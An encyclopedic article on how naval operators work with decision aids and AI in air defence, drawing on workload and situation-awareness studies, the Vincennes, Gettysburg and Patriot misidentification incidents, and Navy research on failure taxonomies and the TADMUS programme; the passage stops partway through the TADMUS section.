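# Human interaction with AI systems in naval tactical applications: what operator studies have found

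## The naval operations room and how studies measure the people in it

Studies of human interaction with AI in naval tactical applications examine how sailors work with software that helps them find, identify and respond to the aircraft, ships and submarines around them. Warships have carried such software for decades. Some of it applies fixed rules written by engineers, some only rearranges a display, and some newer systems learn from data. Software counts as a decision aid if it sorts, highlights, classifies or recommends while a person makes the decision. Researchers have tested these aids on serving officers and university students to learn whether they make people faster or more accurate, how much of the situation people still understand while relying on them, and what people do when the aid is wrong. The subject became urgent in the United States after two incidents in the late 1980s.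 The crew of the frigate USS Stark held fire on an aircraft that then attacked, and the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacker.

### The people in the room

A warship's crew combines sensor information and directs weapons in the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center. Software called the combat management system connects the ship's sensors, displays and weapons. It shows each detected aircraft, ship or submarine as a track, a numbered symbol that it updates over time. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) described a typical American room as having more than 20 consoles with up to eight interface formats, and reported that crews still copied critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad.

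The commanding officer is responsible for everything the ship does, including any weapon it fires. The tactical action officer on watch directs combat on the commanding officer's behalf. Under the tactical action officer, an air warfare coordinator directs the detection and identification of aircraft. The identification supervisor challenges unknown aircraft electronically and, when ordered, radios them questions and warnings. The electronic warfare supervisor watches for radar signals from other craft, since the type of radar often narrows down the type of aircraft carrying it. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, list 11 air-defence posts aboard a cruiser with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence combat system. The others include people who operate the radar, exchange track data with other ships, maintain the equipment and fire the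 missiles.

Most of what these people learn reaches the tactical action officer through separate channels. Iversen and DiVita (2019), in *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants*, list an Aegis terminal, a handset for talking within the ship, a chat program, several web sessions and a radio circuit to the rest of the battle group. Each runs on its own device, and the officer has to combine the information mentally.

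### One unknown aircraft, step by step

A decision aid can take over different parts of this work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which of a system's functions to automate, and how far. The framework separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can leave each one manual, automate it fully or choose a level in between. The degree of automation is how much of the whole sequence the machine does in place of the person.

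When the radar picks up an unexpected aircraft, the radar operator reports it, the electronic warfare supervisor checks whether it is emitting, and the data-link operator looks for a report of it from another ship. Aids at this first step gather information. Software already turns radar echoes into tracks automatically, but people still miss spoken messages in a noisy room. Naval Surface Warfare Center, Dahlgren Division's *Performance in Noise* (2021) describes a planned aid that would show these messages as text. The division's engineers tested six speech-recognition programs on naval jargon mixed with noise. The commercial program Dragon ranked first overall, the open-source Deep Speech coped best with heavy noise, and all six struggled with the Navy's acronyms. Trials with sailors were planned for later.

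To identify the aircraft, the identification supervisor next sends an electronic challenge, called identification friend or foe, which a transponder aboard a cooperating aircraft answers. A civil reply helps, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence, because a transponder can be off or broken. The team then turns to weaker clues, which can fit both threatening and harmless aircraft. For example, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, report that officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but a great many aircraft of all kinds fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for some innocent reason. About a dozen such variables affect the judgement of every track of interest, and several can change at once. Software that labels the track "probable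 airliner" would be doing analysis, the second of the four functions.

Threat evaluation means judging how dangerous each track is and in what order to deal with them. Liebhaber and Feher summarise a series of studies of how US Navy personnel do this. The participants averaged three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea, and they typically used six to 13 of the 18 cues available. Six cues mattered most: where the aircraft came from, its transponder reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how near it was to a civil air lane, and its radar emissions. Participants seemed to guess the type of aircraft first and then check the cues against the values they expected for that type. When a value did not fit, they kept the guess, and in about 36% of such cases they explained the misfit, for example by another cause for the reading or a plausible intention of the pilot.

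The researchers used these findings to build a rule-based aid that rates threat. It checks the six main cues first and looks at the rest only if one of the six is unexpected. Each cue value changes the rating by a set amount. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The aid's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, accounting for about half of the variation, and fell within the range over which the experts differed among themselves. This is decent evidence that the rules imitate experienced officers, but weaker evidence that they are right about a truly ambiguous aircraft, because the aid was judged against the officers' opinions.

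The team can now act without shooting by questioning the aircraft over the radio, warning it, turning the ship or illuminating the aircraft with radar. The pilot's reaction provides new evidence, but this evidence is also ambiguous. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a pilot who ignores a warning may be attacking, may be trying to harass the ship, or may have no radio that can receive the call. The team also has little time. In one setting of Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the team questions an aircraft at 30 nautical miles and warns it at 20. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers the distance between those two points in 72 seconds and reaches the ship less than two and a half minutes later. An aid that proposes "warn now" or pairs a weapon with a target is helping the team choose what to do.

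When the tactical action officer orders an engagement, the missile supervisor fires. Aegis can also fire automatically in a setting called Auto-Special, which launches missiles at a fast anti-ship missile that is very close to the ship as soon as the track meets criteria that people entered beforehand. People still make the decision to fire in this setting, but they make it before seeing the particular track.

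### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person. Studies usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, each person also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one that mattered more, and these choices determine how much each scale counts in the overall score. Many studies skip this step and take the plain average.

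A Swedish navy study gives real numbers to work through. Hindorf, Bäckström and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making during training of a Swedish navy command and control team*, followed the ten-person command team of HSwMS Carlskrona through a damage-control exercise, with no AI or decision aid involved. The team met the same emergency twice in one day. In the morning it worked with magnetic symbols on whiteboards. In the afternoon it worked in a mock-up ship built from containers, where other crew members fought fires and treated casualties. The story escalated in stages, from mined waters to attacks by small boats and a slow, low-flying aircraft, and the team filled in questionnaires after each stage. For the first stage at the whiteboards the average ratings were 64.8 for mental demand, 9.6 for physical demand, 43.8 for temporal demand, 62.7 for performance, 45.7 for effort and 27.9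 for frustration. So:

(64.8 + 9.6 + 43.8 + 62.7 + 45.7 + 27.9) ÷ 6 = 42.4

The published total is 42.5, and a missing answer or rounding would explain the difference. The fourth number is the performance rating, which on the standard form runs from perfect to failure, so a bad result raises the workload score. The Swedish form put "perfect" at 100, and the arithmetic shows that the researchers averaged the rating in without reversing it, so a team that thinks it did well gets a higher workload score. Reversing the scale lowers the whiteboard total to 38.2 and shrinks the gap between whiteboard and mock-up in that stage from 5.6 points to 1.6. Two NASA-TLX totals are comparable only if both studies scored the form in the same way.

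Hindorf and colleagues found no significant difference in total workload between the two settings and recommend the cheaper whiteboard exercise on that basis. Ten people are too few to show that two settings are equal, and the order never varied, so by the afternoon the team knew what was coming. The researchers suggest this as one reason why mental demand in the second stage was lower in the mock-up (58.5 against 70.1). That was one of three significant results among 22 comparisons. The other two were ratings of the ship's combat readiness, which the team put 20 to 30 points higher in the mock-up. The readiness figures need caution because some of the other averages exceed 100, supposedly the top of the scale. Although the paper's title refers to decision-making, the data are the participants' own ratings, and the researchers did not count correct or late orders.

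### Measuring situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The Swedish team rated its own situation awareness from 0 to 100. Self-rating is quick, but an officer who has overlooked a track does not know to lower the score. Three other methods compare what people believe with what is true.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops the simulation without warning and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions such as "which track is closest?" or "which will reach the ship first?", and the researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record. The questions cover the whole tactical picture, and scoring them requires no judgement. But the method interrupts the task and favours people who remember what they could normally look up.

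The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while the task continues and the displays stay visible. A signal tells operators that a question is waiting, and they accept it when they have time. The delay before accepting is a rough measure of workload. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly measures awareness, on the reasoning that someone who knows where to find a fact is nearly as well placed as someone who remembers it. The questions are an extra task, though, and can draw attention to a track the operator had been neglecting.

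With the Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), operators judge statements true or false ("the northern contact has changed course") and rate their confidence in each answer. Their answers are scored for accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, and for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. An operator who is 90% confident on average but right 60% of the time is badly overconfident. In an operations room that controls weapons, this may be worse than knowing little and being aware of it.

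*Performance in Noise* (Holthausen, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) measured awareness with SPAM and workload with the NASA-TLX. Pairs of participants played a tactical scenario as the tactical action officer and the watch officer of a US Navy operations room, with no decision aid. In some trials, the tactical action officer heard speech that was harder to understand. The relationship between awareness and workload differed between the two roles and with how intelligible the speech was, so researchers could not infer a change in awareness from a change in workload, even for two people in the same room facing the same events.

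A closely related Navy experiment suggests how that can happen. In *Auditory Considerations for Command and Control in Multinational Environments* (Brungart, Sheffield and colleagues, 2019), 36 participants with operations-room experience worked in the same two roles while the researchers set the speech reaching the tactical action officer at 50%, 65%, 80% or 100% intelligibility. Both officers reported more workload as the noise rose, even though the watch officer heard everything clearly. Eye tracking showed that people looked less at the visual displays when listening was hard. Requests to repeat a message became more frequent as intelligibility dropped to 65%, then less frequent at 50%, probably because people no longer noticed that someone had spoken to them. The number of requests alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of difficulty.

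Results from other tasks are simpler. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. An aid that reduces workload might therefore improve awareness, unless it does so by taking the operator out of the task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) reports that, in three decades of research, people supervising complex automation misunderstood what it was doing, followed its errors, lost manual skill and had poor awareness when they needed to step in. Some experiments stage this return to manual control, in which the automation has failed or been switched off, to see how people cope.

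### Measuring how people use advice

An aid that flags hostile tracks can flag a hostile track, miss one, flag a track that isn't hostile, or correctly leave such a track unflagged. In each case, the operator can follow or overrule the aid. The invented figures below cover 100 tracks, 20 of them hostile.

| Truth and the aid's advice | Tracks | Operator followed the aid | Operator overruled the aid |
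|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, flagged (hit) | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Hostile, not flagged (miss) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarm) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| All tracks | 100 | 92 | 8 |

The "Tracks" column describes the aid. Its recall, or hit rate, is the share of hostile tracks it flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Its precision is the share of its flags that are right (16 of 24, or 67%). Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tracks it flags (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision depends heavily on how rare hostile tracks are. If the same aid monitored 1,000 tracks of which five were hostile, which is closer to an ordinary patrol, it would produce four hits and about 100 false alarms, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. Experiments usually contain far more hostile tracks than a real watch does, so an aid's precision tends to be higher in the laboratory than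 at sea.

The last two columns describe the operator. Correct acceptance is following the aid when it is right, here 85 times out of 88, or 97%. Correct rejection is overruling it when it is wrong, here five times out of 12, or 42%. (In signal detection theory, the source of the terms "hit" and "false alarm", "correct rejection" also means leaving a harmless track unflagged, so it helps to check which meaning a study uses.) Reliance is how far an operator follows an aid's output, and researchers call it calibrated when it matches how often the aid is right. By that standard this operator seems well calibrated, having followed the aid 92% of the time when it was right 88% of the time. Yet the operator accepted seven of the aid's 12 errors. Person and aid together got 90 tracks right, two more than the aid would have alone, but they still treated four hostile tracks as harmless, the same number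 the aid had missed. An overall rate of agreement doesn't show any of this, which is why the better studies report acceptance and rejection separately.

### Who takes part, and in what

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real situation. At the low end, one person sits at an ordinary computer and classifies symbols on a simplified radar picture, using rules learnt the same day. At the high end, a full team works at realistic consoles with voice circuits, chat and superiors who request reports. The noise experiment falls in between, with two participants in a scripted scenario and two experienced Navy staff playing all the other roles. Simplified tasks give researchers more control and more data. Iversen and DiVita estimate that describing how a team's performance declines under heavier attack takes tens to hundreds of data points, while fleet exercises may supply one or two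 a year. But simplified tasks leave out the competing talk and interruptions that make up a large part of a tactical action officer's workload.

Studies differ in their participants as much as in their settings. According to Hutchins and colleagues, experienced officers mostly recognise a situation from earlier ones and check whether the familiar response will work. They think weighing options step by step may suit beginners with an unfamiliar task. Students have no memory of earlier aircraft that might lead them to doubt an aid, and no habits for the aid to disrupt. Either difference could change the result, in a direction that is hard to predict. An experiment with students can show that one display works better than another for people who have just learnt the task, but a second experiment with sailors is needed to show whether the advantage holds after ten years at sea.

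Few sailors are available for studies, though. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) compared low and high levels of information integration in submarine control rooms. It tested 16 teams of six novices from a university's community pool for a nine-hour day each, and one team of six experts from an Australian naval base for six hours. Having 16 novice teams reduces the effect of chance differences between participants on that comparison, but any difference between the novices and the single expert team may come from naval experience or from the individual traits of those six men.

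## Mistaken shootdowns and what safety analysts drew from them

Few experienced sailors take part in experiments, and no experiment makes them fear for their lives. Accident investigations fill part of this gap by showing, sometimes second by second, what full crews did with real equipment when they believed they were under attack. But investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they can't tell how often crews in the same position judged correctly.

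### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the airliner, which had some 290 people aboard, with two missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, is unusually informative because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the console actions, which investigators could compare with what the operators remembered seeing and saying.

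The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The airport served both airlines and the Iranian air force, which had just moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The flight was 27 minutes late, which made the airline schedule at the identification supervisor's console less useful.

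The senior officers in the operations room looked mainly at four large screens, which showed each track's position, a line for its course and speed, and a label of up to 24 characters that an operator could attach. The screens could not show altitude as it changed. To find an aircraft's altitude, someone had to select its track at a console and read the figure from a text panel called the character read-out. The panel showed only the current altitude, so an operator had to check it twice and remember the first figure to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

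The crew got the aircraft's identity wrong before they got its altitude wrong. Transponders reply in numbered modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent a Mode III code from take-off until the missiles struck, and the ship's main system never recorded any other mode. But the identification supervisor was also using a separate unit, which showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. This unit queried transponders at a chosen place, and an operator had to move its range setting by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the unit kept querying the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far along the sea surface, and the investigators concluded that a military aircraft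 parked at the airfield could have answered.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator attached "F-14" to the track on the large screen. Such a label does not show the evidence behind it. The tactical information coordinator, who helped keep the air picture up to date, challenged the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, but the label stayed. Warnings on the military distress frequency began to address an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". Those on the civil distress frequency addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft, and the investigators thought the pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to that frequency.

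Shortly before the launch, people in the operations room also began to hear that the aircraft was descending, though it never did. The table compares the tape data with what operators later remembered.

| Range from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What operators remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator: already descending |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | Tactical information coordinator: 11,000 feet. An air controller: 7,700 feet |
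| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Tactical information coordinator: 10,000 feet and falling. Another operator: 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | Missile supervisor: 7,000 feet, at a range of 6 miles |

Some of the altitudes that operators remembered date from after the launch. The investigators traced the 7,800 feet that one operator remembered to the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The same number appears in other operators' accounts and in the ship's report to its commander, so several people may have misremembered it as an earlier reading. But the captain and others heard reports of a descent before he fired, which faulty memory cannot explain.

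The investigators offered two explanations for the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already believe. The tactical information coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an F-14 and worried that the officers were forgetting it, so he called out reports whenever there was a gap on the circuit. Liebhaber and Feher's participants later showed a milder version of the same habit in calm conditions. Fogarty's simpler explanation was that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have swapped the two numbers. This fits the reported rate of descent fairly well. The reports had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, and a range falling from 12 to 11 to 10 miles would sound like that to someone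 expecting altitudes in thousands of feet.

A change in track number could also have caused confusion. The airliner's track changed from 4474 to 4131 during the approach, and another aircraft 110 miles away then carried the old number. The timeline shows one operator calling up 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots when it was actually about 385. The investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, and a single five-second selection is weak evidence for any other kind of mix-up.

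Correct information was available to anyone who looked for it. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, with one of his two guns jammed and the ship turning so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. He relied for the air picture on a trusted officer beside him, who was also speaking for the ship on an outside radio circuit. That officer had a character read-out directly in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the aircraft's altitude increasing. The officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The tapes do not show what he looked at, because they did not record console actions at his position or the captain's. The ship's air warfare coordinator, who might have caught the error, was inexperienced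 and had not finished qualifying for the post.

One officer did object after seeing the altitude slowly rising, and jumped up to tell the captain that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard. Two people aboard USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrim flight. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

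Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source. Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it had probably not settled the decision. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, that this one had answered no warnings, and that the captain decided only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He also thought the F-14 label mattered little, since the crew would otherwise have kept treating the track as "unidentified assumed hostile". Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Before the reports of a descent began, the captain had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, which supports Crowe's view. But he then let the aircraft pass 20 miles because the ship had detected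 no fighter radar. He was still open to contrary evidence, so a correct report of a steady climb might have influenced him, which gives Crist's view some support.

The errors spread well beyond the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said in his first public account that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. He later reviewed the investigation that corrected that account.

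Most of the proposed fixes concerned the interface between the computers and their operators. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to find a way to make the transponder unit follow the selected track, and to train crews in simulations that included airliners. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a track was ascending or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist wanted the Navy to measure how stress affected crews in simulated battles. After the accident, the Navy began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

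### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The jets were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The carrier group had launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

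The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with large parts blacked out. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not include equipment among the causes, but journalists who read the released report quoted passages that do.

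The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. The ship's identification friend or foe system was failing intermittently. It showed stale replies, failed to display a secure military mode called Mode 5, and failed to match replies with the tracks that ships share. Link 16, the data network through which friendly aircraft and ships report their positions, had been degraded for weeks. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar of an airborne early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems. Officials told reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The shootdown happened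 even though the Gettysburg was, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air-defence equipment.

The human failures began well before the launch. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the preceding 45 days, and it took no part in planning that night's strikes. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), planners had not fully approved the air-defence briefing or sent it to every unit involved. The cruiser's captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned strike jets to air defence, and observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared in the ship's picture as "unknown". The investigators wrote that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him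 regain it.

Other people could have stepped in. At 11:25 the carrier group's staff lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, where the display had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' judgement that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The verdict is harsher than Fogarty's on the Vincennes, whose captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The Gettysburg investigators called their captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond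 his control, had constrained him.

The people on watch did not know that the identification system was failing, and nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The investigators, as quoted in Air Force Times, used the phrase "expectation and false belief" for the crew's assumption that the identification system and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that crew members relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but this is a reporter's summary of a heavily redacted document.

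A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a crew knows about a fault. Suppose a cruise missile never sends a friendly reply, and a working system misses the reply of one friendly aircraft in 50. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 50. If the system is failing and misses half of all friendly replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds by only two. A crew that believes the system is healthy will treat this weak evidence as strong, even if everyone reasons correctly from what they know.

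### Patriot, and how far the accidents apply to AI

Analysts most often illustrate misplaced trust in a machine with a case on land. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The system ran largely automatically because it was designed for mass missile attacks, and crews had little time to object. A US Defense Science Board review found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more human involvement and a better picture of the surrounding airspace. Poor identification equipment also contributed to the shootdowns.

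The software in all of these accidents was automated and followed rules that engineers had written. None of it had learned from data. The term "AI" does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of software. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) counts hand-written if-then rules as one branch of AI and machine learning as another. For a warship's crew, whether people wrote the rules or the software derived them from examples matters more than whether the software is called AI.

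Some of the human problems would probably remain if the software changed, because they don't depend on how it reaches its output. A short label will still hide the evidence behind it, whether a person or a neural network produced it. A crew can still be unaware that a sensor has failed, and a junior officer's correct objection can still go unheard.

The accidents are a poor guide to how often an aid based on machine learning would be wrong, or on which tracks. The faults aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were specific ones that engineers could look for and repair, such as a range setting that stayed in place or software that failed to match replies with tracks. A learned classifier may be wrong because its training examples included few aircraft like the one it is classifying, and nobody may notice until such an aircraft appears. The Vincennes case also has no example of officers weighing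 a machine's classification of an aircraft, since Aegis, as Crowe pointed out, "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A campaign to make operators more sceptical of automation might have helped in 2003, when Patriot crews accepted mistaken output, and done harm in 1988, when the Vincennes crew trusted one another over a system that was correct.

### Predicting how AI aids will fail

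Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to anticipate such failures before anyone deployed the aids. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports five linked projects they ran over a year. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer, developed the overall taxonomy, and students carried out the other four projects, on decision risk, trust, aids for air and missile defence, and data. The team drew on published literature, invented threat scenarios, workshops and discussions with experts. Their work is an analysis, and they took no measurements of operators.

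In a poster from the same project, Johnson and colleagues sort the ways a system can fail into three broad groups. The aid may give a poor recommendation because its predictions are biased, skewed or uncertain. An adversary may jam it, corrupt it, take it over or read its information. People and the aid may also work badly together, for example because operators trust it too much or too little.

Root causes arise before or after deployment. Before deployment, the training data may omit rare situations, carry wrong labels or contain bias, or the designers may choose an unsuitable algorithm or train it towards the wrong goal. After deployment, live data may be corrupt, or a situation may be too complex for the aid. The poster also lists overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, as a post-deployment cause. Overfitting arises in training,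 so the researchers presumably put it there because its effects would appear after deployment.

Suppose, for example, that an aid labels tracks and has seen few airliners climbing out of a shared military airfield towards a warship. Its root cause is incomplete data, and its failure is a confident "probable fighter". The taxonomy groups the possible remedies under four strategies:

- Inherently safe design makes the model understandable to its designers and removes variables that don't cause the outcome.
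- Safety reserves add margin by checking that the training data are accurate and representative, and by allowing enough time for training and validation.
- Safe fail keeps the system safe when it goes wrong, through manual overrides, explanations, or software that recognises its own uncertainty and hands control back.
- Procedural safeguards are audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation once the system is in use.

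The taxonomy works well as a checklist, but it gives no frequencies, so a navy can't use it to decide which failure to spend money on first. It also lists trust problems as both a root cause and a failure mode. A designer needs to know which they are in a given case, because if operators ignore an aid that is often wrong, training them to trust it would make matters worse.

The student project on trust examined the relationship between operators and future aids. The wider team concluded that the right amount of automation depends on how much decision risk is acceptable and how much time is available. People can weigh options when there is time, but engagement may have to become more automatic when there is not. The Patriot accidents are a difficult case for this advice, because that system was automated to cope with short decision times, which also left its crews little chance to catch a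 mistake.

In the air and missile defence project, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*) divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing whether the target was destroyed, and looked for hazards in each. They then built three scenarios, partly from the experience of two team members at the Missile Defense Agency and one serving Marine officer. In the ballistic missile scenario, operators distrust the automated aid. In the ship self-defence scenario, faults in the training data let a hostile attack through or cause an attack on a harmless target. In the third, on defending a wider area, the aid is biased between strategic and regional priorities. The team rated these risks with a standard US government framework and proposed remedies for each stage of development. The ratings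 are informed judgements and are not based on observed crew behaviour.

A different student thesis at the school shows how hard it would be for an officer to judge such an aid. In her talk, Johnson describes Daniel Edwards's simulations of a ship using a laser against a drone swarm, in which machine-learning models predicted whether the ship would win. With one tactic, shooting the armed drone first, the ship won 100 of 112 simulations, so always predicting a win would be right about 89% of the time. An officer told only that an aid is "94% accurate" would not know how little it improved on that. Of 34 test runs with this tactic, three models got 33 (97%), 32 (94%) and 27 (79%) right. The dangerous mistakes were predicted wins that turned into losses, and the models made one, two and three of them.

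Corrupted training data and jamming are problems for engineers and security specialists to test, but researchers can test with operators how people respond to the bad advice that follows. Five failures in the taxonomy concern operators directly:

- Trusting the aid too much. Researchers can make the aid wrong on selected tracks and measure correct rejection.
- Trusting it too little. Correct acceptance measures this, particularly in the minutes after people have seen the aid make a mistake.
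- Ignoring it. Eye tracking and console logs can show whether people consulted the aid at all before they decided.
- Misunderstanding a recommendation. Before acting, operators can say what they think it means, for example whether "hostile, 70%" describes this aircraft or the aid's general record.
- Introducing errors. A simulator can log wrong entries and neglected settings, including the kind of range setting that misled the Vincennes.

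Several of the proposed remedies also need testing. Johnson favors what she calls metacognition, in which an aid monitors its own uncertainty, alerts the operator and returns to manual operation. Aboard the Gettysburg, even a crude version that announced "identification unreliable" might have changed how the crew interpreted a missing reply. But an aid that shuts off in unfamiliar situations makes operators take over when the task is hardest. Experiments on automation failure, such as those Australian researchers have run on submarine tracking, can test whether people are able to take over in time.

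## The US Navy's decision support system for air defence commanders

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes a joint effort by a Navy laboratory in San Diego and the Navy's training systems centre in Orlando. The programme's main product was a prototype display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, called the decision support system. The software redrew, ranked and annotated data that the ship's computers already held, using preset rules rather than learning from data. In the programme's experiments, its users were naval officers with years at sea.

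### How officers judged unknown aircraft

The researchers first studied how officers decide without help. Hutchins and colleagues report an analysis of 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions by commanders, of which 103 were judgements about what was happening. In 87% of those judgements, the officers matched features of the situation to situations they had met before, as when an officer sees a fast, low aircraft leave a military airfield and recognises an attack. In nearly all the others (12% or 13%; the programme's papers differ), they built a story, meaning a possible explanation for facts that did not fit together. For example, an officer might wonder whether a silent aircraft has a broken radio and check what else would then be true.

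The other 80 decisions were about what to do, but only 20 aimed to end the incident. With the rest, the officers were trying to get more information, manage their resources or put the ship in a better position. They compared several options in about 5% of cases and otherwise recognised a response that fitted.

Because of these figures, the TADMUS designers built the system to help officers understand the situation, assuming that the right action would then usually be obvious. Many earlier decision aids had helped people list options, weigh them and pick the best, which these officers hardly ever did. But a study of how officers decide cannot show that they decide well. The Vincennes crew also matched an aircraft to a pattern they expected, and they misidentified it.

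### What went wrong in the simulator

To find out where officers needed help, the San Diego group overloaded them in a simulated operations room. The scenarios took place in confined coastal waters, with many aircraft whose intentions were unclear. In most scenarios the suspicious aircraft eventually flew away, as they usually do at sea, so the researchers counted the errors a team made during the scenario because they could not score it by whether it shot down the right target.

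Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tallied 148 errors by ten teams in a pilot study. The most common was losing the tactical picture, with 33 cases, though 18 came from a single scenario. Failing to act on something a teammate had reported was next, with 21. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when reporting on, or ordering action against, an aircraft the team had declared hostile.

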